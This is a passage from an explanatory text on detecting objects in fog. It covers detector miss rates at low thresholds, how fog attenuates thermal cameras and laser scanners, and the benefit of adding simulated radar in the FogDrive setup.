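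Lowering the threshold cannot recover an object that the detector never proposed. Even at a threshold of 0.001, between 11% and 18% of the objects had no matching box, so the miss rate could not be held to 10%, however many false alarms were allowed.

### Other sensors

Beyond the visibility limit, the missing information has to come from another sensor. Thermal cameras are one option, but dense fog affects them too. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite reports that fog and light rain hampered both visual and thermal cameras during the drone sightings that closed London Gatwick Airport for 36 hours. Laser scanners measure distance by timing how long light takes to reach an object and return, so the light crosses the fog twice. At 100 metres and β = 0.02, if the fog attenuates the laser as it does visible light, 13.5% of the light reaches the object and about 1.8% remains after the round trip.

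Fog hardly scatters radar waves because they are much longer than light waves. In *FogDrive*, adding radar to a detector that already combined cameras with a laser scanner improved its performance at every fog density. The radar was simulated, so the gain may not be as large on real roads, where radar returns are sparse and reflections from barriers and parked cars can look like obstacles.
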